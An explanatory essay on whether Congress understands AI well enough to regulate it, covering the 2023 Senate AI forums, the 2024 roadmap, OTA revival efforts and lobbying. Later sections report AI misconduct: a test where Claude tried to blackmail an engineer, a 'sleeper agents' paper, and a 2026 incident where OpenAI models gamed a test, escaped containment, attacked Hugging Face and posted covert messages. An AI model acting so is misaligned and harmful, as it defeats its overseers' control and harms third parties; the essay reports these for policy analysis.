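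Later sessions were smaller and freer. Guests argued with one another and senators asked questions, but far fewer senators attended. Besides the four hosts, Miller lists 11 who attended part of the two forums on 8 November, five on 29 November, and two at the session on long-term risks. Guests could also run short of time. The fourth forum gave 16 people two hours, and Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, never got a second chance to speak about bias in lending.

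### The forums and the 2018 hearing compared

| | Senate hearing, April 2018 | AI Insight Forums, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks? | One witness, in reply to senators | 15 to 22 guests a session, who could also answer one another |
| Who asks? | Each senator in turn, for five minutes | Senators only listened at the first forum; later they asked questions, with the hosts as moderators |
| Who watches? | The public, live | Senators and their staff |
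| What record remains? | Video, a full transcript and published written answers | Guest lists, guests' written statements, some opening remarks, and what people told reporters afterwards |
| What does a senator risk by asking a basic question? | A clip that may define their career | The opinion of the people in the room |

The German Marshall Fund thought the Senate's 2023 AI forums should let lawmakers "ask questions without the fear of looking uninformed". It criticised the first forum because a series of prepared speeches did not allow this.

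Meeting behind closed doors also protected the guests. In 2018 Zuckerberg had to admit in public that he could not answer some questions about his own company. In 2023 he gave a short talk on a subject that suited him, and no senator could question him about it. But there is a printed record of the hearing with Altman, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023).

The eighth forum shows how much the setting matters. Schumer gave each of 17 experts 30 seconds or less to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their estimates of the chances that advanced AI would end very badly or very well. On television, that might have made a clip as damaging as Hatch's. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because he thought the outcome depended on decisions people had yet to make. But he also noticed that the guests who put the risk at zero were almost exactly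 those with a financial interest in AI, so the senators still learned something useful about their advisers from a crude question.

### Objections and favourable verdicts

Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He did not see why senators should invite "the biggest monopolists in the world" to advise them and then shut the public out. Elizabeth Warren did attend, but complained that "All of the senators are sitting there, and ask no questions" (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). She also called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making laws.

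Schumer defended the forums by saying that the subject was highly technical and senators needed to hear from experts. He compared the forums to the process behind the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funded American semiconductor manufacturing. The need for experts did not explain why the public could not listen to them. Hawley had provided a good counterexample at an open hearing in May, when he asked elementary questions, made a mistake, accepted a correction and carried on. He and Blumenthal held another public hearing on AI the day before the first forum.

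Other senators were pleasantly surprised. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" from the first forum but said she had learned a lot. Young had expected more disagreement about what government should do.

In December, Lazzaro (2023) made the most direct comparison with 2018 in *2023's most pleasant surprise*. She contrasted the forums with the Zuckerberg hearings, where senators had asked "incredibly misinformed questions", and concluded that senators were now invested and prepared. Her main source was Mike Capps, head of the AI company Howso, who spoke at the seventh forum. He was surprised by "how well-informed the senators were" and saw about 80 staff members taking notes. He thought meeting in private had helped, because nobody was trying to produce a moment for television.

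Capps was there and his account is believable, but it is weak evidence that the Senate as a whole had improved. He attended only one of the nine sessions, and as a guest he had some reason to be polite about the senators. He also said that the senators who came were the ones trying to learn. The questioners in 2018 were there because they sat on two committees, and some had little interest in the subject. A group of volunteers would probably have looked better informed that year too.

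The forums very likely taught some senators something. Outsiders can't tell whether those senators understood AI better than their colleagues had understood Facebook, because they can't go through the questions and count the mistakes, as they can for 2018. The Altman hearing is better evidence, and it suggests a modest improvement. Senators still made errors, but they asked more about how the technology works and followed up more effectively, though they had more time and a witness who wanted to please them.

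### The 2024 roadmap

In May 2024 the four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page "roadmap" based on the forums. Its largest proposal was to raise federal spending on AI outside defence to at least $32 billion a year, a figure from an earlier national commission. It also backed a shared national computing resource for researchers, money for the government's new AI Safety Institute, and legislation against harmful deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI), including sexual images of children.

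The roadmap was much more tentative on regulation, and left most of the drafting to the Senate's committees. Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who attended the seventh forum, wanted a law against using "black box" models, whose reasoning people cannot follow, for high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate model that people could understand was possible. The roadmap's section on high-stakes uses encouraged committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary". The senators had heard a specific proposal and did not adopt it, perhaps because of caution, disagreement among the experts or pressure from industry, but hardly because they had failed to find out what the options were.

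Critics thought the roadmap favoured industry over the public. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of technology companies, and other organisations published a "shadow report" in reply. Several senators had already feared after the first forum that the series would lead nowhere. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a guest at the second forum, had said the important part would come when Congress began "putting pen to paper".

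Schumer had promised legislation within months, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a broad AI law. Brookings, a Washington think tank, had warned during Joe Biden's presidency that his administration's AI policies might not last without support from Congress. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

One of the roadmap's narrower aims became law. The Take It Down Act, which Klobuchar co-sponsored and Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. It does not create the licences for powerful AI models that Graham and Altman agreed on in May 2023.

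## Whether Congress can understand frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

The lack of a broad AI law fit the views of people who already doubted Congress. They argue that the 2018 hearings showed lawmakers did not understand Facebook, that AI is harder to understand than Facebook, and that people who do not understand a technology cannot regulate it. They conclude that Congress cannot regulate AI.

### The argument from Facebook to AI

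The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, cites the 2018 hearings in arguing that Congress should have more expertise. It writes that they revealed "lawmakers' ignorance of this technology", and that Congress passed neither a privacy law nor new rules for platforms afterwards. The charge of ignorance is too harsh, because most of the senators' early questions were sound and Hatch almost certainly knew that Facebook ran ads.

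Others accuse lawmakers of tech illiteracy without mentioning 2018. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, from spring 2026, says that most members are "clueless when it comes to AI" and that few had heard of deepfakes until a robocall imitating Joe Biden reached New Hampshire voters in 2024. The claim about deepfakes is hard to reconcile with the Altman hearing eight months before the robocall, which Richard Blumenthal opened with a clone of his own voice.

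People who think Congress knows too little about AI draw different conclusions. Some would leave AI to the industry. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, wrote that both models for a regulator then under consideration would put industry in charge, and that Zuckerberg had reportedly called Donald Trump about the proposal. Others would have an expert agency oversee it. Josh Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act, for example, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The Brennan Center would rather give Congress its own experts.

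Lawmakers' ignorance of AI is not enough to decide between leaving it to industry, having an agency regulate it and hiring experts to advise Congress. Leaving AI to industry makes sense only if companies will restrain themselves when it costs them money. An agency still needs Congress to write its mandate, fund it and notice when it fails. Congress's own experts are useful only if members listen to them.

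The third step of the argument is also too strong. Congress regulates medicines and aircraft, though few members could explain how a drug works or why a wing stalls. Combs (2026) argued in *The most overrated AI question asked of politicians* that voters should not necessarily expect elected officials to be AI experts. Members do need to know enough to decide what a law should require and to tell good advice from bad.

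### What a law on AI requires lawmakers to know

"Understanding AI" can mean knowing how a company earns its money, knowing what its models can do and what harm they may cause, or knowing how the models work inside. The Hatch exchange was about how Facebook earned its money, which was close to the central issue because the company collected so much data for advertising. Knowing how an AI company earns its money is much less useful for judging whether its model could help somebody break into a bank.

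Developers train a frontier model by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network until its answers improve, but nobody, including the developers, can fully explain how the finished network works. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, concludes from this that "We can't regulate it", at least by traditional means. In an opinion article from his office, he argues that testing is limited because AI labs cannot predict or explain every outcome. This is a better argument than the one from 2018 because it would hold even if every member of Congress were a computer scientist. But it does not justify trusting companies to regulate themselves, since they do not fully understand the models either.

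Most proposed laws depend on knowing what models can do and what harm they may cause. To write a testing law, Congress has to decide which dangerous abilities to test for, who does the testing and what happens when a model fails. It also has to know that a model can pass a test and misbehave later, though it doesn't need to know the mechanism. A reporting law needs a definition of an incident and a deadline, so its drafters must know what tends to go wrong inside AI companies. Liability depends on who suffered harm and who could have prevented it. Drafters of a liability law need to understand the company's business, because the threat of damages works by changing what is profitable. They also need to know that models are hard to interpret, since a victim may struggle to prove why a model did what it did.

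### What members have said about AI

Some members of Congress have shown some understanding of frontier AI. At a House hearing in June 2025, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, and about a paper on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally for months before they act. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said that safety testing might reduce such risks. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better." According to *Congress asks better questions*, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas explained that a modern AI system, rather than a programmer, effectively writes the rules it follows. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the lawmakers' awareness would have been "unthinkable just months ago".

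One hearing reveals little about the other 500 or so members of Congress. *What Washington says about AGI*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tried to cover them all. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. For the post, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the statements on how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about AI endangering humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views.

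Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The author judged roughly 20 members to be "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the prospect of AGI very seriously, and found no obvious partisan split among them. The author said that AI wrote the code for much of the project with little supervision, that they had spot-checked only some of the scores, and that the scores were noisy.

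A more serious problem is that the scores measure attitudes rather than knowledge. Members who have said nothing in public may still know a good deal about AI, and staff may have written what the others said. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, made the list by saying that winning the "war for AI" mattered as much as the dollar's status as the reserve currency, which he could have said without knowing anything about AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, is not on the list.

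The post is more useful on members with technical training. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s. Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia was studying for a master's in machine learning at 75. All three have spoken about catastrophic risks from AI. Most members do not need similar training, because Congress divides its work among committees and members often follow the few colleagues who know a subject.

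Some of the ignorance comes from a lack of access. McDaniel reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate. Critics quoted in Otterbein, Solender and Kight's *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (2026) thought politicians could not grasp how quickly AI was changing unless they used it. Using a tool is a good way to learn what it can do, but it probably won't teach lawmakers much about its rare and dangerous failures.

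Members of Congress showed a range of knowledge on 16 April 2026, when a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Rep. Dave Min's website, describes members with very different concerns. James Walkinshaw feared that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data. John McGuire worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal weapons. William Timmons asked whether it should be illegal for AI to make pornographic images in someone's likeness. The year before, Congress had made it a crime to publish such images without consent, but not to make them. Eric Burlison, who is on the LessWrong list, compared one company's factory automation to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

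Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel a layman's question, whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but wanted the government to fund safety research. Part of his answer was that nobody knew: "We need to know a lot more about how the models work."

### The 23 questions to OpenAI

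House Democrats asked much more technical questions in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems, and said it suspected an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had carried out the attack. It had given them a cybersecurity test, and they had searched for the answers instead of solving it. They exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's infrastructure, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which might have held the answers.

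On 10 August, 29 Democrats sent Sam Altman 23 questions, many in several parts, in a letter that Rep. Casar's office (2026) published. They asked whether the models had the same safety training as OpenAI's public ones, and what scoring incentives the test had given them. They requested the models' "reasoning traces", the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, to see whether the agents had discussed avoiding detection. They also asked whether any model had left notes to help later models escape OpenAI's control and, in the last question, what OpenAI still did not know.

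Several of these questions closely resemble ones that senators put to Facebook.

| Subject | Facebook, 2018 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting failures | How many times had Facebook audited a developer's deletion of data? It gave no number. | How often in the past year had a model used inside the company exceeded its authorised limits? OpenAI gave no number. |
| Paperwork | Had Zuckerberg seen the terms that let Kogan sell data? He had not. | How had OpenAI classified these models under its own safety framework, and who had decided? OpenAI did not answer. |
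| Telling the authorities | Facebook did not tell the FTC in 2015. | Had OpenAI shared information with law enforcement or any agency? Its reply named none. |
| Promises | Would Facebook submit proposed regulations? Zuckerberg said yes, but it proposed none. | Would OpenAI guarantee that this could not happen again? It did not answer. |

The letter shows a better grasp of the technology than most of what senators asked aloud in 2018, but the comparison is not an equal one. Its signers, including Foster, were volunteers from one party. They had no five-minute rule, their staff probably did much of the drafting, and they could draw on weeks of press reports. The questions for the record are a fairer comparison, and some of those were also very good. Not every question in the letter was sensible, since no developer could honestly guarantee that a model it only partly understands will never escape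 again.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline, and referred the Democrats to a conference talk, a blog post and outside reports. Those reports showed that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In a second letter, published on 2 September, Rep. Greg Casar listed nine sets of questions that OpenAI had not answered (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

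Casar could do little more than write again. Members of the minority party cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and the committee chairs decided whether Altman would have to answer under oath. Blumenthal, also in the minority, sent OpenAI his own questions on 9 September, including how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026).

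### Experts for Congress

Until 1995 Congress had an agency for questions like these, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in 1972, after two congressmen, Emilio Daddario and Charles Mosher, had campaigned for it for years. Federal research spending was growing, and the committees overseeing it depended on expert witnesses from the agencies that would spend the money. Mosher called Congress "outmanned and outgunned". The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) explains that a board of six Democrats and six Republicans ran the office, which worked for committees at their request.

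The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 reports in 23 years, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. At the end, it cost $22 million a year. Republicans under Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker in 1995, stopped funding it as part of a push for smaller government. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) says this struck a blow for "ignorance, bias, and deference to private industry". That is a partisan reading, but the closure did leave Congress more dependent on outsiders. Congress never repealed the law that set up the OTA, so it could bring the office back by funding it.

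Zuckerberg's 2018 hearings revived interest in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, and other lawmakers told NBC News (2019) that his appearance had been the biggest impetus. The embarrassment gave the OTA's supporters their best argument in years, regardless of what the Hatch exchange showed.

Congress has filled part of the gap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, made only 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020). It then set up a science and technology team with 49 staff, which has since grown to more than 100. Fellowships also place technologists in members' offices, though critics complain that some have industry links. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative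 think tank, calls the GAO team "better than nothing". He thinks legislators need somebody to help them understand "what they're not being told".

A draft bill that AI lobbyists were circulating in 2026 would, according to the Federation of American Scientists, let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A member of Congress can understand that standard without technical training. Judging whether anyone could prove such a risk before a model's release is much harder, and lobbyists are a poor source of advice on that question.

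On 29 October 2026 Mark Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster and Obernolte introduced a bill to replace the OTA with a Congressional Office of Technology. *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), from Rep. Don Beyer's office, quotes Casten, who was confident about judging energy technologies but could not claim the same expertise in cybersecurity. The new office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks, which suits AI better than the long studies the OTA was known for. But some of its staff might be on leave from industry for up to a year, so it could bring in the bias it is meant to correct.

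The bill also provides no money. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) puts the most recent request for such an office at $6 million. The OTA's last budget would be about $45 million in today's dollars, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Earlier bills to revive the office failed, and this one had about two months to pass before the Congress ended. Kosar said Congress can fund its support agencies as generously as it likes but does not seem to want to, partly because voters think it already has too many staff.

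### Lobbying and political will

Zuckerberg returned to the Senate on 31 January 2024, with the heads of TikTok, X, Snap and Discord, to answer questions about children's safety online. Amy Klobuchar offered another explanation for Congress's record, telling them that bills on the subject had not passed "because of the power of your companies". Robison and Confino (2024), in *If child safety policies 'were working, we wouldn't be here today'*, reported that the five companies had spent $30 million on lobbying in 2023 and had hired one lobbyist for every four members of Congress. Moran wrote that by 2026 six of the largest technology companies employed one for every 1.5 members.

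These figures measure how hard the companies tried, not how well they succeeded. Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026) reports that privacy and free speech advocates, unlikely allies for the companies, were also worried about regulation, and that the House and Senate still disagreed over whether platforms should owe users a "duty of care". Snap had backed the Kids Online Safety Act before the 2024 hearing, against the wishes of the industry's trade association.

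Federal privacy law is a better test, because Congress has had since 2018 to learn about the subject. In 2022 the House committee that had questioned Zuckerberg approved a comprehensive privacy bill 53 to 2. Its members knew enough to agree on a detailed text, but the bill never reached the House floor, after objections that it would override California's privacy law. In spring 2026 Senator Mark Warner complained to Raw Story, "We don't have a federal law on privacy!"

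The same dispute has held up AI legislation. Trump and Senator Ted Cruz want a federal law to override state laws on AI, while many Democrats object that no federal law exists to replace them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that the dispute could block bipartisan proposals for overseeing frontier AI. The disagreement is about who should govern and how strictly, so knowing more about neural networks would not resolve it.

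Support for regulation has also changed independently of how well lawmakers understand AI. Senators favored licensing in 2023. By 2025 some members were asking better technical questions, but the mood in hearings had turned against regulation. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* attributes part of that change to a new approach in the White House. Beyer, who has studied the technology more than almost any of his colleagues, does not blame ignorance either. He told MeriTalk that Congress could not deal with climate change, immigration or the debt, and asked why it should "magically" produce a good framework for AI.

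Other members think limited knowledge is part of the problem. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, told Raw Story that the Senate still lacked "depth and understanding of what we should be doing when it comes to AI". Liccardo has said that Congress must "dramatically increase" its knowledge to legislate meaningfully. Limited knowledge probably does make the laws that pass worse, since members who cannot judge a lobbyist's draft are more likely to accept it. But a lack of will better explains why so little has passed.

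Congress had plenty of AI bills to consider by late 2026. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing frontier models, and they had also proposed the FRONTIER Act. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which Hawley called "pretty modest", would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before release. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate. Two weeks later, Johnson appeared at the White House with Trump, Zuckerberg and other technology executives. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

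Democrats won both chambers in November, and from 3 January 2027 they will have the power to subpoena witnesses, which Casar lacked. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers plan to investigate, including AI companies, data centres and surveillance. Many of the latest entries concern the chipmaker Nvidia and whether it complied with export limits. Its board had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government". Finding out what happened will take documents and sworn testimony more than technical expertise. Some Republicans want answers too. John Curtis of Utah, who holds Hatch's old seat, asked, "Who in our government weighed in?" and "What did they tell the board?"
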